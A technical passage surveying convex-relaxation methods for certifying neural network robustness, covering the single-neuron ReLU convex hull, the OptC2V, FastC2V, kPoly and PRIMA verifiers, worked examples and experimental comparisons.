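- ℓ({1}) = ℓ({2}) = 0,
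- ℓ({1, 2}) = −1.

Two pairs (I, h) meet the conditions. With I = {1} and h = 2, the inequality is y ≤ x₁, because ℓ(I) = 0 removes the last term. With I = {2} and h = 1, it is y ≤ x₂.

The pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper line is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. This is the average of the two new limits, so it is never below the smaller of them. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the ReLU returns 0. The new limits, 1 and 0, force y = 0, while the triangle allows y up to 0.5.

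The example also shows why the theorem describes the whole hull. The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) splits the square in two. In the half where x₁ ≥ x₂, the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have outputs 0, 0 and 1, and the plane through these three points is y = x₂. Over this half, every point on the plane is a weighted average of true outputs, so a convex relaxation has to contain it and no valid upper limit can be lower. The same argument gives y = x₁ in the other half.

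With n inputs, the same construction splits the box into n! pieces, one for each order in which the walk can raise the inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used a property called submodularity to prove that each piece's plane stays above the ReLU on the rest of the box too. For a ReLU, many of the n! planes are the same, because reordering the inputs before h, or those after h, doesn't change the plane.

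### How many inequalities there are

If d inputs have non-zero weights, the number of upper inequalities for an unstable neuron is at least d and at most

⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d, and ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. For d = 2, both limits are 2. For d = 10, they are 10 and 1,260, and for d = 100 the upper limit is about 5 × 10³⁰.

Both extremes occur with inputs between 0 and 1 and all weights equal to 1. With b = −½, raising any one input to 1 activates the ReLU, so the set I must contain all inputs but one, which leaves d choices. With b = −⌈d/2⌉, about half the inputs must be high to bring the pre-activation to 0, and the number of ways to choose them is the largest possible.

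### How far off the triangle can be

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an example showing that the gap between the triangle and the convex hull can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds up n inputs, with n even, each between −γ and γ. If the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, they sum to 0 and the ReLU returns 0. This point is a corner of the input box, so the hull allows only y = 0 there. But the pre-activation ranges from −nγ to nγ over the whole box, so the triangle allows any y from 0 to nγ/2 at the same point. With a hundred inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of 50 where the true output is 0.

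Tjandraatmadja and colleagues state more generally that for every n, there is a neuron and a point at which the gap is at least a fixed multiple of n. However, the pre-activation's range also grows with n, so in the example the gap is always a quarter of the range. The gap depends on the point too, and the new inequalities help most near the edges of the box. At the centre, where all inputs are 0, the hull also allows y = nγ/2, since the centre is halfway between a corner with output nγ and a corner with output 0.

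### Finding a violated inequality

A verifier can't list 10³⁰ inequalities, but it can check a candidate point, such as the solution of an LP, against all of them by finding the one that sets the lowest limit on y at that point. If the point satisfies this inequality, it satisfies all the others. Finding an inequality that the point violates, or establishing that there is none, is called separation.

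Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do this as follows:

1. For each input with a non-zero weight, compute how far it has moved from its low end to its high end, (xᵢ − pᵢ)/(qᵢ − pᵢ). The result lies between 0 and 1.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
3. Start with I empty and add inputs in this order as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
4. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative is h.
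5. Compute the right-hand side of the inequality for I and h, and compare it with the candidate's y.

In the example, suppose an LP returns x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 0.5, which the triangle allows. The fractions are 1 and 0, and input 2 comes first because its fraction is smaller. Adding it gives ℓ({2}) = 0, which is allowed. Adding input 1 as well would give ℓ({1, 2}) = −1, so h = 1. The resulting inequality is y ≤ x₂. Since x₂ = 0 here, the LP's value y = 0.5 violates it by 0.5.

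The greedy order works because the problem is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a fixed capacity with whole or partial items while keeping their total value as low as possible. Here the capacity is ℓ(∅), the largest pre-activation. Adding input i to I uses wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) of this capacity and raises the limit on y by wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ). The increase per unit of capacity is therefore the fraction from step 1, so taking the inputs with the smallest fractions first keeps the limit as low as possible. Only part of the last item, h, fits.

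Sorting takes O(n log n) time. A weighted-median algorithm can find the cut-off without a full sort, which reduces the time to O(n). This is asymptotically optimal, since evaluating a neuron with n inputs already takes O(n) time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues implemented the sorting version.

In theory, fast separation also lets the ellipsoid algorithm, a general method for linear programming, optimise over the full relaxation in polynomial time despite the exponential number of inequalities.

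### OptC2V

OptC2V uses the inequalities as cutting planes, meaning valid inequalities that it adds to an LP because they exclude the current solution. "C2V" stands for "Cut-to-Verify". To compute one bound, OptC2V

1. solves the triangle LP;
2. runs the separation step for every earlier neuron at the LP's solution, and adds the most violated inequality of each neuron that has one;
3. solves the enlarged LP;
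4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed three rounds.

The two-pixel network from the DeepPoly example shows the effect. Its pixels x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, its first hidden layer computes x₅ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and x₆ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and x₇ = x₅ + x₆. The true maximum of x₇ is 2, but back-substitution gives 3. Treat x₇ as the quantity to bound. The successive LPs can then go like this:

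| LP | Pixels (x₁, x₂) | x₅ | x₆ | Bound on x₇ | Inequality added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | x₆ ≤ 1 − x₂ |
| Second | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂ |
| Third | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | none |

At (1, 1) the true value of x₆ is 0, so the first LP's solution is spurious, and separation finds an inequality that excludes it. The second LP's solution is at the corner (1, −1), where x₅ is too high, and the bound stays at 3. Separation then finds a second inequality, and adding the two gives x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2, which is exact. No choice of lower slopes or tighter intermediate bounds would have given this bound, because the triangle LP has a maximum of 3.

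OptC2V computes the intermediate bounds in the same way, moving forward through the network. For each neuron, it first uses interval arithmetic to check whether the ReLU is stable. If it is, no LP is needed. Otherwise OptC2V copies the current LP, runs the rounds of cuts, records the bound and discards the copy. The next bound starts from the triangles with no cuts, since a different objective leads to a different spurious solution. The solver reuses its previous solution as a starting point, so the LPs after the first are usually faster. OptC2V keeps the tighter of the LP bound and the interval bound.

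Tjandraatmadja and colleagues deliberately kept the implementation simple. It adds every inequality that the solution violates by more than 10⁻⁵, although experience with integer programming suggests that adding only some of them would save time. OptC2V still certified more images than the plain triangle LP on all seven networks they tested.

However, the results on convolutional networks are not strict proofs. Very small weights made those LPs numerically unstable, and the solver sometimes reported that no solution existed. The researchers therefore set weights and computed bounds below 10⁻⁵ to zero, and they acknowledge that the resulting LP only approximates the network.

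### FastC2V

The same inequalities can improve back-substitution, which needs no LP solver. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines and, for each bound it wants, takes four steps:

1. In a backward pass, it substitutes lines layer by layer until only pixels remain, and records the pixel values at which the resulting expression is largest.
2. In a forward pass, it computes a value for each neuron from those pixels, using the lines that the backward pass inserted in place of the ReLUs.
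3. At each neuron, it runs the separation step on these values. If they violate an inequality, that inequality replaces the neuron's upper line.
4. It repeats the backward pass with the new upper lines and keeps the better of the two bounds.

Separation requires a value for every neuron, but back-substitution gives values only for the pixels, so a forward pass is needed to compute the rest. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that the completed point is optimal for the relaxation with one lower and one upper line per neuron, so it can be used for separation in the same way as the LP solution in OptC2V.

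For x₇ in the two-pixel network, the first backward pass gives x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is largest at x₁ = 1. The pixel x₂ has dropped out, and in such cases FastC2V uses the middle of its interval, here 0. The forward pass gives x₅ = x₆ = 1.5. Separation finds that x₅ violates x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂ and x₆ violates x₆ ≤ 1 − x₂, and FastC2V replaces both upper lines. The second backward pass then gives

x₇ = x₅ + x₆ ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

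So FastC2V gets the exact bound here after a single replacement, but the gain is often smaller. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give an example of a network with four ReLUs in which the bound on the output falls from 4 to about 3.83, while the true maximum is 3.

FastC2V can also fail to improve a bound, because each new line replaces the old one. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, y ≤ x₂ is tighter than the triangle's line at (1, 0), where it limits y to 0 instead of 0.5, but looser at (0, 1), where it limits y to 1 instead of 0.5. An LP can use both inequalities, but back-substitution can use only one upper line per neuron. The researchers found that repeating the procedure more than once brought no further improvement, and they suspect this trade-off is the reason.

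FastC2V can therefore be looser than the triangle LP, but it certified more images on six of the seven networks. This suggests that one well-chosen upper line often helps more than keeping both of the triangle's lower lines.

### A single neuron, and a box of inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their relaxation single-neuron because each inequality bounds the output of only one neuron, and none describes how two neurons of the same layer vary together. It still overcomes the single-neuron barrier, because that barrier applies only to verifiers that relax each activation as a function of its scalar input.

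The theorem also assumes that the inputs can take any combination of values in the box. This is true for pixels, but in deeper layers the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons that depend on the same pixels, so the network can't produce most of the combinations. The hull is then the tightest relaxation for the box, but not for the combinations that actually occur.

As an example, let t be a pixel between −1 and 1, and let two neurons compute x₁ = max(0, t) and x₂ = max(0, −t). Both lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is the absolute value of t, which is never more than 1. A neuron in the next layer that computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) therefore always returns 0. Back-substitution can prove this:

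x₁ + x₂ ≤ (0.5t + 0.5) + (−0.5t + 0.5) = 1.

The pre-activation is at most 0, so the verifier can set y = 0. Theorem 1 uses only the two separate intervals and again gives y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂. At t = 0, the first-layer triangles allow x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, so these inequalities alone would allow y = 0.5, which is looser than the triangle with good intermediate bounds.

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* that leaving out separate bounds on the pre-activation makes the relaxation much looser, possibly looser than the triangle LP. OptC2V avoids this problem because it starts from the triangle LP and only adds constraints to it.

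### The mixed-integer formulation behind it

Theorem 1 grew out of earlier work by five of its six authors. Anderson and colleagues wanted to solve optimisation problems that contain a trained network exactly, with a mixed-integer program. The standard approach gives each ReLU a variable δ that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is not. With f for the pre-activation and l and u for its bounds, the constraints are

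y ≥ 0, y ≥ f, y ≤ f − l(1 − δ), y ≤ uδ.

Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0, and δ = 1 forces y = f. Integer programmers call this a big-M formulation, after the large constants that switch constraints on and off. A solver begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an LP. Eliminating δ from that LP leaves the triangle relaxation, so the exact method starts from the same loose bound as the incomplete methods.

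Anderson and colleagues found a formulation whose LP is as tight as possible for one neuron. It still has only one extra variable per ReLU, but it has an inequality for every set I of inputs:

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ wᵢqᵢ)δ,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over all the others. If l and u come from the box, the empty set gives y ≤ uδ and the full set gives y ≤ f − l(1 − δ). The big-M formulation thus uses two of these inequalities and leaves out the rest. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, the sets {1} and {2} supply the missing limits y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂.

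Anderson and colleagues call such a formulation ideal, which means that δ is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set. Eliminating δ gives the convex hull of Theorem 1, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues include this derivation as a second proof. Separation is also simpler while δ is present. The verifier can find the most violated inequality without sorting, because I contains exactly the inputs whose fraction of the way from low end to high end is at most δ.

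A compact alternative describes the same hull with few inequalities instead of exponentially many. It splits each input into two parts, one for the active case and one for the inactive case, and constrains the parts separately. Each neuron therefore needs its own copy of its input vector. Between two layers of 100 neurons, this formulation needs 10,100 continuous variables, compared with 100 for the big-M formulation. Anderson and colleagues report that it also tends to perform poorly in branch-and-bound solvers.

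A verifier that never branches does not need δ. Keeping it would add a variable for every neuron without tightening the bound. It would also be awkward to handle in back-substitution, which works only with the neurons' own values. Removing δ made FastC2V possible.

### Faster solvers for the same relaxation

The most computationally demanding part of OptC2V is the LP solver, which has to solve several increasingly large problems for each bound. De Palma and colleagues replaced it with two algorithms for graphics processors. They used Anderson and colleagues' formulation with added bounds on the pre-activations, and noted that their algorithms would also work without δ.

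Both algorithms work on the dual problem, where any non-negative multipliers for the constraints give a valid bound, so the calculation can stop at any time. The dual is difficult to work with because each of the exponentially many constraints needs its own multiplier.

The first algorithm, Active Set, starts with multipliers for the big-M constraints only and improves them by gradient steps. At intervals it runs the separation step, adds multipliers for the most violated inequalities, and then continues the gradient steps. This is much like OptC2V, except that Active Set doesn't wait for an optimal solution before it adds the next inequality. In the experiments it used at most seven of the additional inequalities per neuron.

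Active Set needs more memory with every inequality it adds. The second algorithm, Saddle Point, avoids this by storing a few sums per neuron instead of the individual multipliers, which affect the bound only through those sums. At each step, it moves toward a solution in which at most one inequality per neuron has a non-zero multiplier, and it uses separation to find that inequality. These steps require an upper limit on the multipliers, and the algorithm can miss the best bound if the limit is too low.

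De Palma and colleagues compared both with Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, at ε = 5/255. Gurobi added one inequality per neuron to the big-M relaxation. Active Set started from the result of 500 steps on the big-M constraints alone. After 600 steps of its own, its bounds were better on average than Gurobi's and took about a twentieth of the time. They improved considerably when it ran two to four times as long. Some of the speed difference came from hardware, since Gurobi ran on a CPU, but Active Set also produced better bounds in less time on a CPU.

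This comparison measured how tight the bounds were and did not count certified images. Gurobi was also limited to one round of cuts, where OptC2V uses three, because solving repeated LPs would have taken too long. Saddle Point's bounds varied more from image to image, and with few steps it rarely improved on the big-M relaxation. When it ran longer and started from the result of a short Active Set run, it gave tighter average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time.

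## How kPoly bounds small groups of ReLUs together

An inequality in kPoly can limit several outputs of a layer together, for example the sum of two, whereas each inequality in OptC2V limits one neuron's output. Singh and colleagues call the relaxation k-ReLU, where k is the number of neurons in a group. kPoly is the verifier that combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly.

### The best relaxation of a layer

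Take a layer of n unstable ReLUs with pre-activations x₁, …, xₙ and post-activations y₁, …, yₙ. Let S be the convex set of values that the verifier has computed for all neurons up to and including these pre-activations. The tightest convex relaxation of the layer that a verifier can derive from S comes from a case distinction:

1. Choose a sign for every pre-activation. For a positive sign, require xᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ = xᵢ. For a negative sign, require xᵢ ≤ 0 and yᵢ = 0.
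2. Intersect S with these constraints. Every ReLU is linear on the resulting piece, so this step loses nothing.
3. Repeat this for all 2ⁿ choices of signs, and take the convex hull of all the pieces together.

With Q standing for one choice of signs, the formula is

S_best = conv(⋃ (S ∩ Q)), over all 2ⁿ choices Q.

A layer with 200 unstable ReLUs has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ cases. Müller and colleagues point out two more difficulties. The set of possible inputs to the layer can have exponentially many corners, and the time needed to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

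Even this relaxation would leave some true properties unproved. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a verifier that computes the best relaxation of every layer would still return inexact bounds on some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

### The k-ReLU construction

k-ReLU applies the same case distinction to k neurons at a time:

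1. Partition the layer's neurons into groups of k.
2. For each group, bound every sum of its pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. These octahedral constraints define a set P of possible inputs to the group.
3. Intersect P with each of the group's 2ᵏ sign cases.
4. Compute the convex hull of the resulting pieces, as a list of inequalities in the group's k pre-activations and k post-activations.
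5. Add the inequalities from all groups to the LP.

Singh and colleagues partition the neurons by grouping those with large triangle relaxations together, because these neurons have the most precision to regain.

Ideally, P would contain exactly the combinations of pre-activations that S allows for the group. Computing that set means projecting S, which has a dimension for every neuron so far, onto k dimensions, and this takes too much computation. kPoly instead encloses the projection with octahedral constraints. Each of the k coefficients can take three values, and setting them all to zero constrains nothing, which leaves 3ᵏ − 1 constraints. For k = 2, these are upper limits on x₁, −x₁, x₂, −x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. As Roth notes, 2k of the constraints are the neurons' intermediate bounds. The others are relational, meaning that they involve at least two neurons, and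 there are 4 of them for k = 2 and 20 for k = 3.

kPoly obtains the limits by back-substitution with DeepPoly. It treats each sum as if the layer had an additional neuron that computed it. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues found that the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 gave the most precise results. Roth considers it an open problem whether some other set of constraints of the same size would be better in theory.

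kPoly computes the convex hulls with cdd, an existing software library. It first finds the corners of each piece from the piece's inequalities, then pools the corners of all 2ᵏ pieces and converts them into inequalities that describe the hull.

### A joint constraint, worked out

Singh and colleagues illustrate k-ReLU with a network whose first layer is the same as in the DeepPoly example. The pixels x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

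- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂,
- x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄),
- x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆ and x₈ = x₆ + 1.5,
- x₉ = max(0, x₇) and x₁₀ = max(0, x₈).

The task is to prove that x₉ ≤ 4. (The caption of the paper's figure gives x₉ ≤ 2, which is a misprint, since x₉ reaches 4 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1.) Neither x₇ nor x₈ can be negative, so the last two ReLUs are stable and x₉ = x₇.

The triangle relaxation limits x₅ to 0.5x₃ + 1 and x₆ to 0.5x₄ + 1, which gives

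x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + x₄ + 3 = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3 ≤ 5.

An LP solver can't improve on this bound. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the pre-activations are x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 2, and the two triangles allow x₅ = 1 and x₆ = 2. In the real network, x₅ = 0 at this input.

Now let x₃ and x₄ form a group. Both lie between −2 and 2, and back-substitution shows that x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ and x₃ − x₄ = 2x₂ do too. Together these constraints describe a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). In this example, the diamond contains exactly the pairs (x₃, x₄) that the network can produce.

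The four sign cases cut the diamond into four smaller triangles that meet at (0, 0). Their corners, with the outputs of the two ReLUs, are:

| x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | 2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The convex hull of these five points in four dimensions has five faces, each of which passes through four of the points. The corresponding inequalities are x₅ ≥ 0, x₅ ≥ x₃, x₆ ≥ 0, x₆ ≥ x₄ and

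2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2.

The first four inequalities also belong to the triangle relaxation. The fifth is new. The last column of the table shows that it holds at every corner of the hull, so it holds everywhere in the hull.

The triangles' upper lines are missing from this list because the joint constraint implies them. Adding x₅ ≥ 0 and x₅ ≥ x₃ gives 2x₅ ≥ x₃. The joint constraint then gives

2x₆ ≤ 2 + x₄ + (x₃ − 2x₅) ≤ 2 + x₄,

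which is the line x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1. Exchanging the two neurons gives the line for x₅.

Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, the joint constraint becomes x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. The upper line for x₆ gives x₆ ≤ 2. Adding these two inequalities gives x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆ ≤ 4, which is exact and proves the property.

### Where the gain comes from

If only the intermediate bounds constrained a group's inputs, P would be a box. The inputs could then vary independently, so the convex hull of all the sign cases would be the Cartesian product of the separate triangles. The joint relaxation is tighter than the separate triangles only because of the relational constraints, which in the example exclude pairs such as x₃ = x₄ = 2.

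Singh and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 compares k-ReLU with the triangle relaxation for the same S. If P is strictly smaller than the box for at least one group, the theorem states, then the k-ReLU relaxation of the layer is strictly smaller than the triangle relaxation. The proof compares the two relaxations one group at a time:

1. If P is smaller than the box, its intersection with each sign case is no larger than the box's, and the hull of smaller pieces is no larger either.
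2. In every sign case, each neuron lies on one of the two branches of its ReLU. All pieces of the box therefore lie inside every neuron's triangle relaxation, and so does their hull.

So k-ReLU is never looser than the triangles, but the word "strictly" in the theorem is slightly too strong. The argument shows only that the group's own relaxation shrinks. The relaxation of the whole layer also includes the constraints of S, which may already exclude every point that k-ReLU removes. For example, suppose S restricts two pre-activations to exactly the region with corners (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and back-substitution returns the loose bound x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1.5. This bound cuts a corner off the box, but over the region that S allows, the joint relaxation allows the same outputs as two separate triangle relaxations. Right after the theorem, Singh and colleagues write more cautiously that k-ReLU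 is "typically" strictly more precise.

### Groups of five

Larger groups keep more dependencies, but their exact hulls soon take too long to compute. A group of five has 242 octahedral constraints and 32 sign cases, and its hull has ten dimensions. According to Müller and colleagues, the best exact algorithms take about v^(d/2) time for v corners in d dimensions. The hull for a group of k neurons has 2k dimensions, so the exponent is k. kPoly computes the hull directly only for groups of two or three.

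For a group of five neurons, kPoly's approximation takes all ten subsets of three, computes the hull for each, and keeps all the resulting inequalities. Each hull has only six dimensions and requires 26 octahedral constraints and 8 sign cases. The approximation misses any inequality that can only be found by considering four or five neurons together.

It still retains more than a partition into threes would, because each neuron shares at least one subset with each of four others instead of sharing a group with only two. However, it requires more hulls. A layer of 150 neurons needs 50 hulls when split into 50 groups of three, but 300 when split into 30 groups of five. Singh and colleagues show that the approximation is at least as tight as a partition into threes if every group of three lies inside one of the groups of five and the octahedral bounds are at least as good.

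### Dependencies that the groups miss

k-ReLU ignores dependencies between neurons in different groups. In the one-pixel network on which the triangle LP failed, for example, k-ReLU gives the exact bound only if the partition puts both hidden neurons into the same group.

Dependencies between unstable and stable neurons can also get lost. Mao and colleagues show this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). A stable neuron passes x₂ on to the next layer, and only the neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) is unstable. Its triangle relaxation gives

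x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₂ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. Since k-ReLU considers only unstable neurons jointly, it has no second neuron to add to the group and returns 1.5 whatever the value of k. A relaxation that also took the stable neuron into account would contain the inequality max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound.

### Two uses of the constraints

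kPoly can use the joint constraints while it is still computing intermediate bounds. After DeepPoly has bounded the neurons of a layer, kPoly selects those that feed a ReLU and can take positive values. (A neuron that is never positive has output 0, so there is nothing to improve.) For each selected neuron, it solves two LPs with the k-ReLU inequalities of the earlier layers in place of DeepPoly's lines. The tighter bounds then give a smaller DeepPoly relaxation of the neuron's ReLU. In the example, this refinement lowers the upper bound of x₇ from 5 to 4 before kPoly processes the last ReLUs.

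The k-ReLU constraints can also help prove the final property. If DeepPoly alone fails, kPoly adds them to an LP for the network and checks the property again. This requires far fewer LPs than solving two for every hidden neuron.

Singh and colleagues refined the intermediate bounds only on four fully connected MNIST networks. They used k = 3 on the smallest, which has six layers of 100 neurons, and k = 2 on the other three. On the convolutional networks and a residual network, they used the joint constraints only to verify the final property. On the two largest convolutional networks, they kept the triangles for the first three ReLU layers and used groups of five for the rest. On the remaining three networks, they kept the triangles for the first ReLU layer and chose k for the later layers so that kPoly computed at most 500 hulls for groups of three.

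On the fully connected networks, kPoly also encoded the ReLUs exactly in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) when it refined the bounds for the second ReLU layer. The results on these networks therefore reflect both the MILP and the joint constraints.

### How much the joint constraints add

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues varied only the group size. They propagated a perturbation region with ε = 0.015 through an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons and measured the volume of the box formed by the ranges of the ten class scores. The last column below gives the side length of a ten-dimensional cube with the same volume, which is the geometric mean of the widths of the ten ranges.

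| Relaxation | Volume of the output box | Equivalent side length |
|---|---|---|
| 1-ReLU (triangles) | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 29 |
| 2-ReLU | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.9 |
| 3-ReLU | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 3.5 |

Bounding neurons in pairs instead of singly shrinks the typical range by a factor of about five, and bounding them in triples shrinks it by a further factor of 1.7. The differences in volume look much larger because each volume is the product of ten ranges. The box is also a poor guide to how many images kPoly can certify, because certification depends on the differences between scores, not on their separate ranges.

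In a more direct test on the first 100 regions for a small convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 neurons, kPoly certified 20 regions with triangles and 35 with k-ReLU. It didn't refine intermediate bounds on this network, so the joint constraints in the final LP account for the whole difference. The triangle version averaged 9 seconds per region. Singh and colleagues don't report a k-ReLU time for these 100 regions, but kPoly averaged 477 seconds per region over all 980 tested on this network.

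When they also replaced the area-based partition with a random one, kPoly computed looser bounds but still certified 34 regions. A difference of one region in a hundred is too small to show that the area rule helps certification, at least on this network. Roth lists how best to form groups as another open problem.

### The reviewers' objections and a later comparison

The three reviewers of Singh and colleagues' NeurIPS submission had doubts mainly about the experiments. One complained that the paper gave only time limits for the LP and MILP solvers, not total running times. These mattered because solving an LP for every refined neuron could make the method impractical on large networks. The same reviewer called the networks tiny and pointed to earlier work on a network with 107,496 hidden units. Another called the choice of groups and of the constraints that define P arbitrary.

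The third reviewer asked for comparisons with a verifier that uses only LPs and one that uses only MILPs, because kPoly combines both and readers can't tell from its results alone how much the joint constraints contribute. The reviewer also worried that the certified percentages, such as 45% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, were far below what others had achieved on networks trained to be certifiable. The authors' response added a standard benchmark network but tested it on only 100 of 10,000 images, which the reviewer said were too few to support a conclusion.

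The published paper addresses some of these points. It reports average total times of under eight minutes per image on every network, and it includes a residual network with 107,496 neurons. On that network, kPoly certified 245 of the 290 correctly classified images tested, only two more than DeepPoly. The paper's closest equivalent to an LP baseline is the comparison with triangles on 100 regions, and it has no MILP baseline.

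A year later, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues supplied the LP baseline by running the triangle LP on seven of the nine networks, with the same radii and again on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000. By its published counts, kPoly had certified more images than the LP on six of the seven. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, kPoly certified 506 images and the LP certified 307. The LP also took longer on that network, averaging 2,825 seconds compared with 464 for kPoly, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues warn that the times may not be comparable.

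The exception was the large convolutional MNIST network, where the triangle LP certified 743 images and kPoly certified 736. This is probably because the triangle LP method solved LPs for the intermediate bounds throughout the network, whereas kPoly took these bounds from DeepPoly and used an LP only for the final property. On this network, better intermediate bounds apparently helped slightly more than joint constraints in the later layers.

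Tjandraatmadja and colleagues didn't run a pure MILP verifier either, so it is unclear how close kPoly comes to exact verification. They did attack the networks with gradient descent, which gives an upper limit on how many images a sound verifier can certify. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the attack failed on 911 images, so up to 405 images may be robust even though kPoly didn't certify them. On the small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the limit was 482 and kPoly certified 399, so at most 83 uncertified images are robust.

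## How PRIMA handles many groups and other activation functions

Müller and colleagues designed PRIMA to remove two limits of kPoly. First, kPoly can process only a few groups because it computes each group's convex hull exactly, which takes several minutes for four ReLUs. Most of these groups share no neurons, so kPoly loses the dependencies between them. Second, kPoly works only for ReLUs, which are linear once the verifier has fixed the sign of their pre-activations. Sigmoid and tanh are curved on every interval, so splitting their inputs into finitely many cases can't make them linear.

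PRIMA relaxes an activation layer in four steps:

1. Choose many overlapping groups of k neurons.
2. Enclose the possible inputs of each group with octahedral constraints, as kPoly does.
3. Compute joint inequalities for the group's inputs and outputs with the Split-Bound-Lift Method.
4. Add the inequalities from all groups to the LP.

PRIMA first runs a faster analysis, DeepPoly or GPUPoly, and solves the LP with the joint constraints only if that analysis fails to certify the image. If the LP also fails, PRIMA can tighten the intermediate bounds with further LPs or encode some of the ReLUs exactly in a MILP.

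### Choosing the groups

A layer of 100 unstable neurons contains 161,700 groups of three, which is too many to process. PRIMA therefore sorts the neurons by the volume of their single-neuron relaxations and divides them into sets of n_s neurons. Within each set, it picks groups of k neurons so that no two groups share more than s neurons. For ReLUs, n_s is usually large enough for one set to hold the whole layer.

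The overlap limit s strongly affects the number of groups. With s = 0, the groups are disjoint, so 100 neurons give at most 33 groups of three. With s = 1, two groups may share one neuron but not a pair. The 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs and each group uses up three, so there can be at most 1,650 groups. With s = 2, PRIMA could use all 161,700 possible groups.

When s = 1, a neuron can share groups with up to 98 others, whereas one of kPoly's groups of five pairs it with only four. In an early version of their paper, Müller and colleagues say the number of groups increases by up to two orders of magnitude.

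Neurons in different sets never share a group, so a larger n_s lets PRIMA relate more pairs of neurons. At s = 1, the maximum number of groups in a layer grows roughly in proportion to n_s, and more groups make the LP larger and slower to solve. A larger k captures dependencies among more neurons at once, but each group takes longer to process. Increasing k from three to four raises the number of octahedral constraints from 26 to 80 and the number of sign cases from 8 to 16.

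Müller and colleagues measured these effects on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, which the kPoly paper counts as six layers. They used ε = 0.026 and the first 100 test images. The network classifies 99 of these correctly, and attacks succeed on 9 of those, so a verifier could certify at most 90. The column with the maximum number of groups comes from counting pairs or triples as above.

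| n_s | k | s | Maximum groups per 100 neurons | Certified images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangles only | 1 | – | – | 21 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 150 | 26 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 315 | 28 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 5,700 | 28 | 67.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 155 | 28 | 54.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 1,650 | 28 | 16.6 |

The whole gain comes from the first few hundred groups. Allowing more overlap or larger groups takes eight to ten times as long and certifies no more images, although a test on 99 images could easily miss a small improvement. The researchers still used n_s = 100 in most of their ReLU experiments, and ETH Zurich recommends that value for its ERAN software.

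The joint constraints help more when the intermediate bounds are tight. When the researchers also refined these bounds with LPs, the triangles alone certified 27 images and the joint constraints with n_s = 100 certified 45, a gain of 18 images compared with 7 without refinement. Tighter bounds on a group's inputs give a smaller joint relaxation, which improves the bounds in later layers.

A second experiment, on a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, showed that the exact choice of groups matters less than having enough of them. It measured how much the joint constraints raised the lower bound on the score difference above the triangle LP's bound, a more sensitive measure than the number of certified images. With a tenth of its usual groups, PRIMA kept 37% of the improvement. Replacing all the groups with the same number of random ones reduced the improvement by about 10%, and PRIMA needed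 about twice as many random groups to make up the difference. Random selection leaves some neurons out and makes some groups overlap heavily.

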